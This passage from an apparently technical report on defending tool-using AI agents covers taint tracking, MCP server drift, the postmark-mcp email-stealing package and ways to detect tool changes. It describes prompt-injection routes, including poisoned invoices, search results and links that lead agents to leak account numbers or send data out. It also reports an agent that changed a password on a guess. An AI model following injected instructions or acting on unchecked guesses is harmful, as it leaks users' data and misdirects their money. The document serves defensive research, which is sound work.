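|---|---|---|
| The company asks the agent to pay today's invoices | The conversation is trusted | The conversation is trusted |
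| `read_email` returns an invoice | The text makes the conversation untrusted | A variable holds the text, and the conversation stays trusted |
| The agent needs the supplier's name and the amount | The main model reads them | The quarantined model copies them into untrusted variables |
| The agent proposes `find_supplier` | The call and its argument are untrusted | The call is trusted, but the name is not |
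| The agent proposes `send_payment` | The call is untrusted, so the policy blocks it | The call is trusted, but the supplier number and amount are not |

The supplier number in the last row comes from the company's own records, but it is untrusted because a stranger's email determined which record the tool returned. If the policy required every argument to be trusted, FIDES would block the payment too. The company therefore needs what researchers call endorsement, a step that deliberately raises a label. A manager could provide it by checking the supplier and the amount.

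Hiding text also fails when the agent has to react to what an email says, for example by deciding whether it contains an invoice. FIDES can get a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model and show only that answer to the main model. The answer is still untrusted, and an attacker may be able to flip it, but it is too short to contain instructions. FIDES records each answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.

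A malicious invoice could still manipulate the quarantined model into reporting $24,000 instead of $2,400, and FIDES would pass on the wrong number as untrusted data. Isolation stops the invoice from making the agent call a different tool, but someone still has to check the amount.

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses a similar separation. Costa and colleagues say its planner writes code, so software can follow each value from one line of the plan to the next, much as in the three-line program above. Tasks in which an email determines the next step should be difficult for this design too, because the planner has to write the code without reading the email.

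### What FIDES stopped, and what it stopped doing

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden attacks on which FORGE lost about a fifth of its ordinary tasks. The main tests used GPT-4o. Without any policy, an ordinary planner carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. FIDES still carried out 21, because its planner could choose to open an untrusted variable. With policies on, neither planner carried out any.

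That perfect result shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, and the labels in this test were unusually good. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face, and if it wrongly labels a field as trusted, an attack through that field will pass the same checks.

The cost in ordinary work was high, and it varied with the kind of task:

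| Tasks | Completed with no policy, ordinary planner | Completed with policy, ordinary planner | Completed with policy, FIDES | Tasks with a fixed sequence of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 57.1% |

In runs without attacks, FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner under the same kind of policy. Travel tasks were the exception. The policy allowed many travel tools to run in untrusted conversations, so it didn't reduce the number of tasks the ordinary planner completed, while FIDES made the work harder for the model.

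The last column helps explain the losses by giving the share of tasks for which one sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains. FIDES should, in principle, be able to complete all of these, but it fell far short in office work and travel, largely because GPT-4o confused variable names or did not use the quarantined model when it should have. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary planner doubled to 16 points. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

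In banking, however, FIDES with GPT-4o was already close to the limit. Many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill, which the policy is meant to prevent. A stronger model cannot complete these tasks unless the company relaxes the policy or adds an endorsement step. The yes-or-no answers described above might make some of them possible, but the researchers did not include those answers in the evaluation. The invoice agent's work resembles these banking tasks more than any others in the benchmark.

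Some of the successes are also less reassuring than they look, because hiding data can lead an agent to guess instead of stopping. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The model saw a large amount, decided the transaction was suspicious, and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule, because the model had read only trusted data, and the task counted as completed.

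Costa and colleagues say that calls to the quarantined model add delay and use more tokens, but they measured neither. They suggest asking several questions in one call, which would reduce both.

### Tracing influence after the event

FIDES labels data that might have influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tries to establish whether that data did influence the action. It searches the log of a finished run for three kinds of flow.

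In the simplest case, the agent copies or rewrites untrusted text into a tool call. NeuroTaint adds a unique marker to each tool result and checks whether the marker turns up later. It then looks for shared wording. If it finds none, it compares meaning, first with the whole source and then passage by passage, so it can match a paraphrase of one malicious paragraph on a long web page.

The second kind is the language-model version of an implicit flow. In one test, a poisoned search result told the agent to send its findings to an outside address before running any code. The agent did so, although the content it sent contained none of the instruction. To detect this, NeuroTaint uses another model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call if the search result had been neutral. That model also estimates its confidence in the prediction, and nobody has calibrated those estimates.

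In the third kind, the agent stores text in its memory and uses it days later. NeuroTaint saves the label with the text, so the label returns when the agent retrieves the text.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 misses involved text that the agent had rewritten several times or retrieved from memory, and the other three involved influence on the agent's choice of action. Most false alarms came from outputs that happened to cover the same topic as an untrusted source, or that repeated facts the model already knew.

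The researchers also used FIDES as a detector, and it did badly. On four of the 20 agent frameworks in the benchmark it reported nothing, perhaps because its rules did not fit their tools. On the other 16, it flagged 108 of the 160 scenarios with a flow and 106 of the 160 without one, so an alarm gives a reviewer practically no information about whether a flow occurred. This is over-tainting in a new setting, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because FIDES's designers built it to prevent possible attacks, not to identify actual influence.

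A detected flow may be harmless. Every legitimate payment by the invoice agent uses an amount from a stranger's email, so a perfect version of NeuroTaint would flag them all. Cai and colleagues therefore had a second model review the 203 flagged scenarios. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, the combination caught 89.5% of the harmful cases with no false alarms. That is encouraging, but the final decision again depends on a model's judgement.

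The audit needed little computation, averaging 0.25 seconds per unit of execution and 457 tokens per question about influence. Even if all of the invoice company's 20,000 daily tool calls counted as units, the audit would need only about 83 minutes of computing a day. But like HardTaint, it reports after the event, when the money may already be gone.

### Where the burden moves

Processor time is a much smaller concern for agents than for ordinary programs. A taint tracker for an ordinary program runs at almost every instruction, while one for an agent runs once per message or tool call. Even if labeling took a full millisecond for each of the 20,000 calls, it would add only 20 seconds a day. The techniques that made libdft and HardTaint fast would therefore save the company almost no processor time.

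Extra model calls add much more overhead. Suppose each of the company's 2,000 daily runs has to extract details from one hidden email. The main model makes one call to request the extraction, and the quarantined model makes another to perform it. At 3.3 seconds per call, the average in AgentBouncer's tests, the two calls add 6.6 seconds to each run, and the company makes 4,000 more model calls a day. More precise labels can require still more calls. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies which messages influenced a reply, then generates the reply again from those messages alone.

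The main drawback of tracking is probably the work it blocks. If the company lost tasks at the rate FIDES did in banking, an employee would have to handle about 46 of every 100 invoices. Endorsement by a manager would return many of them to the agent, but it would take up the manager's time.

Labels also need much more maintenance for an agent than for an operating system. Kemerlis and colleagues could describe all 344 Linux system calls once, and TaintDroid could treat everything from the GPS receiver as a location. Such interfaces change slowly. An agent's sources and sinks are its tools, and for each tool somebody has to decide whether to trust each field it returns, which arguments may contain untrusted data, and what else it reads or changes. If an agent uses 50 tool servers, a vendor's update could make one of these decisions out of date on any day.

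An outdated label can let untrusted text through without triggering an alarm. FIDES allows one label to cover every field in a tool result. Suppose the company labels the result of `find_supplier` as trusted, and the vendor then adds a `notes` field that suppliers can edit. The new field inherits the trusted label, so strangers can write text that goes straight into the main model's conversation. Labelling each known field separately, and treating any other field as untrusted, would prevent this.

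FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which is reasonable for a fixed set of reviewed tools. If the agent loads new descriptions from a vendor's server every day, an attacker who controls the server can put instructions in a description, and the tracker will treat them as the company's own. The company should therefore show the model only descriptions that a reviewer has approved.

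TaintDroid loses track of data that leaves the phone and comes back in a network reply, and taint tracking for agents has much the same limitation. If another of the company's agents copies a stranger's account number into the vendor's supplier database, `find_supplier` will later return that number as part of a trusted record. NeuroTaint's saved labels would help only if the vendor stored them with the data. As a workaround, the company can keep its own list of the account it last paid for each supplier. If the record shows a different account, the monitor should hold the payment until an employee has phoned the supplier.

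The most useful lesson from taint tracking may be to track less. HardTaint became practical because static analysis identified the few values worth recording, and a data-flow review can identify them for an agent. The invoice agent handles a lot of text from strangers, but only the supplier, the account and the amount determine where the money goes and how much is paid. The company can require the supplier number to come from `find_supplier`, forbid any account number taken from an email, and let the amount come from the invoice once a manager has approved it. The monitor can enforce these rules without labelling every sentence the model writes. Until someone has assigned proper labels to a new tool, the monitor should treat the tool's results as untrusted and refuse to pass it untrusted arguments.

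## How far running tools drift from what was reviewed

The more often vendors change their tools, the more work it takes to keep rules, labels and approvals up to date. The best evidence, from the official MCP registry, suggests that a company with dozens of servers should expect a change every few days, although most servers go months without one.

### How often registry records change

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in that time, and 19,099 different server names appeared at least once. Bharti hashed each server's record in every snapshot, so any edit to a record would produce a new hash.

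On a median day, 1.47% of the records changed. The changes were very unevenly spread among the 18,748 servers that Bharti could observe over at least ten intervals between snapshots:

| Changes to the server's record | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,096 | 75.2% |
| 1 | 2,183 | 11.6% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,594 | 8.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 525 | 2.8% |
| 10 or more | 350 | 1.9% |

The most active 5% of servers made 61% of all the changes. Some of the stable servers joined the registry partway through and had less time to change, but including only servers with a longer record of observations hardly altered the result.

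New servers change the most. Among servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Past changes also predict future ones. Of the servers whose records changed in the first half of the period, 31.2% changed in the second half, compared with 4.4% of those that had been stable.

### Why the daily rate does not compound

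It is tempting to convert 1.47% a day into a shelf life for a review. If every server had the same chance of changing each day, the share that had changed after n days would be:

`share changed = 1 − (1 − 0.01465)^n`

Here 0.01465 is the daily rate before rounding. Bharti compared this prediction with what happened to real groups of servers:

| Time since the start | Share changed, by compounding | Share changed, as measured |
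|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% |

The formula fails because it assumes that each change is equally likely to hit any server. If one of 100 servers changes every day and the other 99 never do, the daily rate is 1%, and compounding predicts that 26 servers will have changed after 30 days, but only one will have. Changes in the registry are also concentrated, though less so. Its 15,805 changes came from only 4,652 servers, an average of 3.4 each.

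The 30-day figure is the most reliable of the three measurements because three groups with non-overlapping 30-day periods had similar results (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%). The 89-day figure depends on servers from the first weeks of the study, when the registry was much smaller.

At the end of the study, 36.7% of servers had a current version less than 30 days old. That share is close to the 35.8%, but both are wrong as measures of drift. The 36.7% includes servers that had only just joined, and the registry replaces a server's publication date every time its developer releases a version.

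The measured share estimates the chance that a month-old approval no longer matches the server's record. It understates the work of keeping up, because it counts a server once however often it changes and leaves out new servers. In the first version of the paper, Bharti used this share to estimate that about 20 server descriptions changed each day across the registry, but a direct count gave 38.7.

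### What "daily" means for 50 servers and for one

If the invoice company's 50 tool servers behaved like the registry as a whole, about 0.7 records would change on a typical day, or 22 changes in 30 days. Those changes would come from only about six servers, so a security team that approved all 50 at the start of the month would find 44 records unchanged at the end. Compounding the daily rate would give an estimate of 32. If all 50 servers changed as rarely as those in their tenth week, there would be only about one change every three days.

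A single server has about a one in eight chance of any change to its record within a month. Some servers change daily. Kraishan found one that had published 1,159 versions in a registry less than a year old, an average of more than three a day. Such frequent change is very unusual, so "tools change daily" is roughly true of a large collection of servers but not of a typical server.

The company's rate could be quite different, because businesses don't choose software at random from a registry. The median server in Kraishan's data had one star on GitHub, a rough sign that few people use it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MCPEvol-Bench* that servers requiring access keys change more often than others because companies maintain them, though they did not measure this. Most of the invoice company's vendors probably run servers that require keys.

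A single server can also offer many tools. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) launched a random sample of servers from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The 195 that worked offered an average of 14 tools each, with a median of eight and a maximum of 300. At that average, fifty servers would give the company about 700 tools to track.

### What developers change between versions

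Kraishan's figures at first seem to contradict Bharti's. The census covered 21,643 servers in August 2026 and compared consecutive versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. Just over half of those had changed their description, software packages or network endpoints. As a share of the whole registry, however, that is 21%, which is close to Bharti's result:

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of servers with several versions | Share of all servers |
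|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 4,547 | 51.1% | 21.0% |
| At least one silent change | About 3,610 | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Endpoint moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Kraishan counts a change as silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. This includes every rewritten description, even if the developer only corrected a typo. Most of the 40.6% therefore consists of servers with edited descriptions, and the word "silent" makes the figure sound worse than it is. Moves to a different host are a better measure of what a reviewer should worry about, even if most of them are routine.

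Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. The median leaves out every server that never changed, and it presumably counts from when the developer first publishes the server, which is when early mistakes come to light. A server that is six months old when a company reviews it probably changes much less often.

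### Whether drift is a warning sign

Kraishan also scanned the servers' source code for weaknesses. Among 6,699 servers with several versions and available code, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one. If 10% of the stable servers had a finding, about 25% of those with a silent change would, which is 2.5 times the share.

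A finding is also not the same as a real weakness, and the scanner's pooled precision of 0.56 hides large differences between types:

| Type of finding | Severity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency with no fixed version | Low | 0.93 |
| Passing a caller's credential on to another service | High | 0.79 |
| Network access without authentication | High | 0.71 |
| Web requests to unchecked addresses | Medium | 0.71 |
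| Careless handling of secrets | Medium | 0.38 |
| Unnecessarily broad access | Medium | 0.24 |
| Command injection | High | 0.17 |

The pooled figure gives each type equal weight because Kraishan checked 42 findings of each. Weighted by the number of servers affected, precision would be about 0.68, since unauthenticated network access was by far the most common finding. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 7.6% of scanned servers had a high-severity weakness, compared with the 11.1% the scanner flagged. One person judged all the findings, so the precision figures depend on that person's standards.

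If false alarms were equally common among drifting and stable servers, they would tend to hide a real association rather than create one. But they may be more common among drifting servers, because larger projects contain more text for the scanner to match by mistake and plausibly publish more updates. In a separate analysis, Kraishan reported that findings became much more likely as the number of files grew. The comparison that produced the 2.96 did not adjust for size or age.

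Kraishan scanned each server's code only once, so the study can't show that an update introduced a weakness. Kraishan attributes both frequent silent changes and weak code to developers without a mature process. The association between the two can help a reviewer decide which servers to examine first, but it doesn't justify rejecting a server for changing. A server that never changes may have had a weakness since its first release.

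### Changes that the registry doesn't record

Neither study could observe changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. The description that Bharti tracked is a summary of the server, at most 100 characters long, not the text a model reads to learn what each tool does. When the invoice company's vendor added `edit_bank_details` on Tuesday, it didn't have to update its registry record, so Bharti's method would have counted that server as unchanged.

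Bharti found 861 servers in the registry whose descriptions stated how many tools they had. Developers raised that number 248 times, once from 8 to 27 in a day, and lowered it 17 times. These counts are the developers' own claims, but they suggest that an agent with access to everything on a server will usually gain abilities over time.

Liu and colleagues made the closest measurement of the tools themselves, comparing tool definitions across 9,273 past versions of 515 npm servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%, so fewer than half survived unchanged. The most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. This is far more change than the registry records show, but the two results aren't comparable because Liu and colleagues measured from each server's first version to its latest, an average of 18 versions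 per server, and did not report how many days that took. A new version on npm also doesn't reach an agent until someone installs it.

None of these studies gives a daily or monthly rate of change for running servers' tool lists. *Exposed by Design* compared live lists, but its scanner requested them only about 30 seconds apart, or before and after a single tool call. This method can detect changes during a session but not changes made a week later.

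A tool's behaviour can also change when its version number doesn't. *ProbeID* (2026) tests tools by comparing their responses over time. In its tests, reinstalling four servers at their recorded versions changed the behaviour of three tools. One possible reason is that a package with a fixed version can still install newer versions of the libraries it depends on.

These studies also can't show how quickly permissions widen, because registries and package histories don't record the access that an organisation's administrators and users grant to its agents. The invoice company would have to work that out from its own access records.

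### How harmless edits affect an agent

Drift can lower an agent's performance even when every update is an improvement. Liu and colleagues had a language model make five rounds of realistic changes to 123 servers while keeping the original functions working. They gave agents the same tasks before and after the changes, and another model scored the results out of 10. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools lowered scores the most, while removing them made little difference.

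One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. At first, the agent gave the ticket tool the two city names and got back trains for all stations in both cities. A later version of the tool's description added that a second tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up one code for each city and searched only between those two stations, so it missed other trains. The new description was accurate, and the old way of calling the tool presumably still worked.

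The invoice agent could fail in the same way. If a new description of `find_supplier` recommended searching by tax number, the agent might stop finding suppliers whose invoices don't include one. A security review of the new description would find nothing wrong.

### Servers that disappear

Some servers change by vanishing. The available measurements differ enormously, mainly because they cover different things:

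| Study | What it checked | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exposed by Design* | Servers found on the public internet | 3 days | 41.6% became unreachable |
| Liu and colleagues | Servers on the Smithery hosting platform | 12 weeks | The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% |
| Bharti | Names in the official registry | 88.6 days | 0.7% were missing at the end |

The first figure comes from two scans in July 2026. Three days after the first scan had confirmed 464 servers, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer responded. According to the study, these included temporary software previews, automated test runs and programs on developers' laptops, so many were probably never meant to last. Compounding this rate would again be a mistake, because it would leave fewer than 1 in 200 servers after a month, and Liu and colleagues' weekly checks show nothing like that on Smithery.

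The registry's figure is low because a server can stay listed after it stops working. Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen npm servers from the registry. Of these, 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, 37.5% failed, and 13.3% needed credentials. Afsar tried each server only once, so some failures may have been temporary.

A server that goes offline is usually less dangerous than one that changes, because the work stops and somebody notices. If the supplier server went offline, the invoice agent could not look up suppliers. The greater security risk would come if an employee then rushed to connect an unreviewed replacement.

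Names can also disappear from the registry and come back. Bharti counted 778 such returns, and in 43 of them the record had changed. The data doesn't include ownership, so it can't show whether any of those names had passed to someone else.

### The update that copied every email

In September 2025, an update to the npm package postmark-mcp added code that stole users' email. The package let agents send messages through the email service Postmark. Postmark said that the package was an impersonation and that the company had no connection with it. Someone had copied the code of Postmark's real server and published it under the same name. The early versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the package's developer.

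The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the package was harmless for two days, although accounts of the case often present it as a betrayal of trust built up over a long time. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, with 1,500 downloads a week, but The Hacker News reported only 1,643 downloads in total. Koi sells a product that screens such packages, and it admits that its estimate of about 300 organisations using this one is a guess.

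The public database OSV listed the package as malicious in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) on 26 September, nine days after the bad release. The developer had probably already deleted it from npm by then. Deleting it prevented new installations, but existing copies kept forwarding email until their users removed them.

Several checks that a careful company might rely on would have missed this change. Koi says nothing else in the new version was different, so the tool's name, description and schema would have matched the reviewed baseline. A runtime monitor on the agent's calls would have shown the correct recipient and text, because the server added the hidden recipient after the call arrived. To catch the change at runtime, the company would have needed to inspect the messages the server sent.

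A company that had reviewed an earlier version and refused automatic updates would have been safe. A company with the same policy that first installed the package on 18 September would have locked in the malicious version, unless its reviewer had read the code or sent a test email and checked every recipient. The simplest protection was to ask Postmark whether the package was theirs, since the answer would have ruled out all versions, even the harmless ones.

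## Detecting a change and deciding whether to review again

The postmark-mcp update left the tool's definition unchanged, so no comparison of definitions would have revealed it. Many other changes do show up when a program compares the running system with the reviewed baseline, and a company can build a routine around that comparison:

1. Record the baseline, including each tool's definition, server address, version and permissions, the agent's model, and some sample responses.
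2. Compare the running system with it at every connection, after every notice of a change, and just before any call that moves money, sends data out or alters records.
3. Classify each difference by what it newly allows the agent to do.
4. Continue, restrict the tool to its approved uses, or suspend it, which means hiding it from the model and refusing its calls.
5. Review the change if necessary, then record a new baseline.

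Few clients detect a tool change and ask for a new review by default. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined eight products in September 2026 to find out what happens when an approved tool starts accepting more inputs. It determined the behaviour of six, and none of them asked for a new approval. VS Code ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval stays valid however the schema changes. Vercel's AI SDK can report changed definitions, but only if a developer turns the feature on.

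### Binding an approval to its exact content

Content binding ties an approval to a hash, a short code computed from the approved text, so any edit voids the approval. Separate hashes for the description, the schema and the server's address make it easy to tell a reworded description from a new argument.

Bharti checked a scanner's judgements of 18,543 registry descriptions. In a first comparison, 781 of the descriptions appeared to have changed since the scanner judged them, but in 34 cases the only difference was that one program had removed extra spaces before hashing and the other had not. Of the 747 real mismatches, 379 were already out of date when the scanner judged them, because it was reading a delayed copy of the registry. A company should therefore prepare text the same way each time before hashing it, and fetch definitions from the server itself. Expiry dates on the judgements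 would have helped very little, since only 13 of the 747 had expired.

Content binding misses any change outside the hashed text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found two releases of a Git server that had the same definition for a tool, but the same call created a file in the older release and returned an error in the newer one. DBHub, which connects agents to databases, had a similar fault. One release let a call change data in read-only mode, and a later one refused the same call. In both cases the newer release was safe, so the danger would come from a rollback or a forgotten copy of the old version.

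### Comparing again just before the call

A tool's version can also change after an agent proposes a call but before the call runs. If a call doesn't specify whether a new repository should be private, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server makes it private and version 1.3.0 makes it public. Kim and Kang had a model propose such a call under the newer version, then rolled back to the older one before the call went out. The call was still valid, but it would now create a public repository.

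Waiting for human approval makes it more likely that a tool will change before the call is sent. Suppose a manager takes an hour to approve a payment, and the vendor changes `send_payment` in the meantime. The manager approved what the call meant under the old version. Before sending the call, the host should compare the tool's current definition with the one the model read. If they differ, the host should discard the call and have the agent propose a new one. Stating every important argument also helps. Calls that explicitly asked for a private repository had the same effect on both versions of GitHub's server.

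Kim and Kang propose a more selective method, which analyses a server's source code to check whether a pending call would have the same effect under the new version. In a test with six pending calls, it allowed the three that would still create private repositories and blocked the three that would create public ones. Refusing every call after a version change blocked all six. Their method requires source code and a reviewed profile of each server, so the invoice company could not use it for the supplier server, whose code is private.

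### Signed and versioned definitions

A hash can reveal that a definition changed, but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP in which the provider signs each definition with a private key. The signature covers the name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. On receiving a definition, the client takes these steps:

1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
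2. It looks up the version that the user last approved.
3. It asks for a new approval if the version number is higher, or if the content has changed under the same number.
4. If the version is older than the approved one, it follows the company's policy to allow it, warn or block.
5. It stores the newly approved version, its hash and its permissions.

A client that held Postmark's public key could have rejected the fake package immediately, because the impersonator could not sign as Postmark. The fourth step could also help with rollbacks like the GitHub one.

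Bhatt and colleagues present ETDI as a defence against providers that turn malicious after approval, but it works only if the change alters the signed text. If a provider changes only the code, the old signature remains valid. ETDI allows a definition to include a hash of the backend's interface contract, which formally describes the requests the backend accepts and the responses it returns. Checking the hash would catch some further changes, but only if the provider supplies it honestly. The line of code that copied every email in postmark-mcp would probably not have changed such a contract.

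### Testing what the tool does

*ProbeID* describes a detector that examines a tool's responses instead of its definition. When a company admits a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 valid test calls and records the responses, leaving out details that change with every call, such as timestamps. Later, it repeats a secret selection of these calls and scores how much the new responses differ from the recorded ones on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is too high, it refuses the tool. The selection has to be secret because a malicious server that knew the test calls could answer those correctly and misbehave on all others.

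If a tool now gives different answers to a fraction φ of possible inputs, the chance that at least one of m random probes will reveal the change is:

`chance = 1 − (1 − φ)^m`

Eight probes have a 94% chance of revealing a change that affects 30% of inputs, but only a 34% chance of revealing one that affects 5%. With 32 probes, the chance of revealing the 5% change rises to 81%. The chance of refusal can be lower than these figures because the threshold has to allow for normal variation.

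The researchers tested ProbeID with an agent that performed 16 tasks using four servers. They replaced the servers with copies that had the same definitions but returned some wrong values:

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 (6.3%) | 20 of 1,159 (1.7%) |
| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
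| Probe calls | 0 | 126,428 |
| Tasks counted as successful | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

This protection did not reduce the benchmark's task success rate, but that rate is a poor measure of whether the work was right, because the benchmark also counted every task as successful when 15 of the 16 had received wrong values. The clearer drawback is the extra traffic, about 95 probes for each call the agent made. A simpler rule that looked for exactly matching responses, with at most 32 probes per check, needed only 8,412 probes and left 22 wrong values. Neither version refused any call when the servers were genuine.

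All 20 remaining wrong values came from two tools that the probes could not test properly. One performs calculations on stored arrays of numbers, and the probes referred only to arrays that did not exist. The other converts units in batches, and none of the seven different probes available for it used a conversion that had changed.

Probes also miss effects that don't appear in the response, such as a hidden copy of an email. Some tools are unsafe to probe. For example, a test call to `send_payment` would send real money. If the vendor offers a test account, the invoice company could probe the tool there, but the test system might not run the same code as the live one.

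### Changed data and changed behaviour

The researchers also repeated the same calls to 59 tools on 16 real servers for 77 days. Seven tools drifted beyond their normal variation, although every server's recorded version stayed the same:

| Tools | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Readings and forecasts | The weather |
| A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation | The difference score rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55 | Unknown, but probably in the service behind the tool |
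| Two file tools and a tool on a demonstration server | The wording of error messages | A reinstallation, which probably brought in a different version of a library |

None of these changes was evidence of malice. The weather tools were working correctly, so their data had changed but their behaviour had not. The documentation tool is harder to judge because either new documents or a new ranking method could have changed its recommendations.

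To distinguish a change in a tool's behaviour from a change in its data, a company can choose probes whose answers should stay the same, such as a lookup of an invented supplier in a test account. If `find_supplier` starts returning several suppliers for a number that should match only one, its behaviour has changed and it needs another review. If it returns a new bank account for Northfield Paper, the tool may be working correctly. The new account still matters, but the rule that holds such payments for a phone call is a better response than another review.

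When the researchers applied the exact-match rule to their final measurements, it rejected only three of the seven tools that had drifted. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded probe, too few for the rule to give a result.

### Choosing a response

For security, checking whether a new version of a tool accepts anything new is more useful than checking whether it still accepts old calls, as software developers usually do. Ameur and colleagues give the example of Desktop Commander, which lets agents run commands on a computer. One update added an optional argument called `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a company's rules about safe commands might no longer hold under a different interpreter.

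Their system, SchemaCaps, compares the old schema S with the new schema S′ and keeps the approval only if:

`πK[S′] ⊆ πK[S]`

K is the set of arguments that matter, and πK is the set of value combinations that a schema allows for those arguments. The condition holds if the old schema already allowed every combination that the new one allows. Every argument belongs to K unless someone has marked it as harmless. If a call omits an argument, SchemaCaps uses the default declared in the schema, so it also takes changed defaults into account. It cannot detect a default that exists only in the server's code.

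Ameur and colleagues applied this test to 604 releases of 39 servers. Of 580 schema changes that kept old calls working, 412 allowed something new. In at least 76 of them, a new or wider argument affected something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs.

The invoice company could respond to changes as follows:

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same schema | Keep showing the model the approved wording until the new text passes a screen and a set of saved tasks | Wording can contain hidden instructions or lead the agent to use tools differently |
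| New optional argument | Reject calls that use it; suspend the tool if it pays, sends or deletes anything | The agent has a new choice, and the server may apply a default of its own |
| Narrower schema | Continue, and repeat the probes | The schema allows less, but the code may have changed too |
| New tool | Block it until someone needs it, then recheck the whole graph | It may complete a dangerous path |
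| Wider permission | Withhold it until a review | Existing tools may reach more data, and the server may offer new tools |
| New host | Suspend every tool on the server until the vendor confirms the move | Someone else may be receiving the data |
| New model | Rerun saved tasks and attack tests before switching | The permitted paths are the same, but the agent may choose among them differently |

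Kraishan similarly recommends asking users to consent again when there is a new host. Saved tasks are worth the effort because harmless edits can confuse an agent. In Liu and colleagues' tests, planning errors rose by 34.1% and reasoning errors by 35.6% after servers changed.

### Why one new tool means rechecking the whole graph

Suppose the email server adds `fetch_document`, which opens a link from an email and returns the file. The invoice agent can also read supplier records, so a malicious email could tell it to add Northfield Paper's account number to the end of a link and open that link. Whoever runs the website would then receive the number. Without `fetch_document`, the agent couldn't send it there. A reviewer who considered the tool alone might approve it within a minute because it changes no records.

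Adding a tool to an agent that has n tools creates up to 2n new connections, because data may be able to pass in both directions between the new tool and each existing one. The invoice agent has three tools, so there are up to six connections to consider. An agent with access to all of the company's roughly 700 tools would have up to about 1,400.

Checking only those connections could still miss a dangerous path that starts and ends at old tools. For example, another agent might have a tool that returns scanned contracts as images and a tool that emails plain text to customers. The agent's model can't read images, so the contracts can't leave by email. A new tool that extracts text from images would let the agent email the contracts' text to customers, even though the tool seems harmless by itself.

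The reviewer should therefore add the new tool to the graph, label it and repeat every check on the whole graph. Xavier and colleagues' graph searches take well under a second, so checking only part of the graph would save little time. Most of the work is deciding what the new tool can receive, return and change.

### How much reviewing this creates

At the registry's median daily rate of change, the company's 50 servers would produce about five changes a week:

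`50 × 0.01465 × 7 ≈ 5.1`

One server update can alter many tools, however, so the number of decisions depends on the rule for asking again. Ameur and colleagues counted the new approvals that each rule would have required in their sample:

| A new approval is needed if | Existing tools | Including 907 new tools | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | 2,911 | Changes behind an identical definition |
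| The input schema changes | 1,197 | 2,104 | The same, and rewritten descriptions |
| Old calls might stop working | 617 | 1,524 | The same, and the 412 changes that allowed something new |
| The schema may allow something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 1,552 | Changes behind an identical or narrower schema, and rewritten descriptions |

On average, each update in the sample would have required about 5.2 approvals under the strictest rule and 2.7 under SchemaCaps. If the company's five weekly changes were similar, it would face about 26 decisions a week under the strictest rule and 14 under SchemaCaps. Blocking new tools until someone asks for them would reduce the 14 to about six. At 15 minutes per decision, those six would take an hour and a half a week, compared with six and a half hours under the strictest rule.

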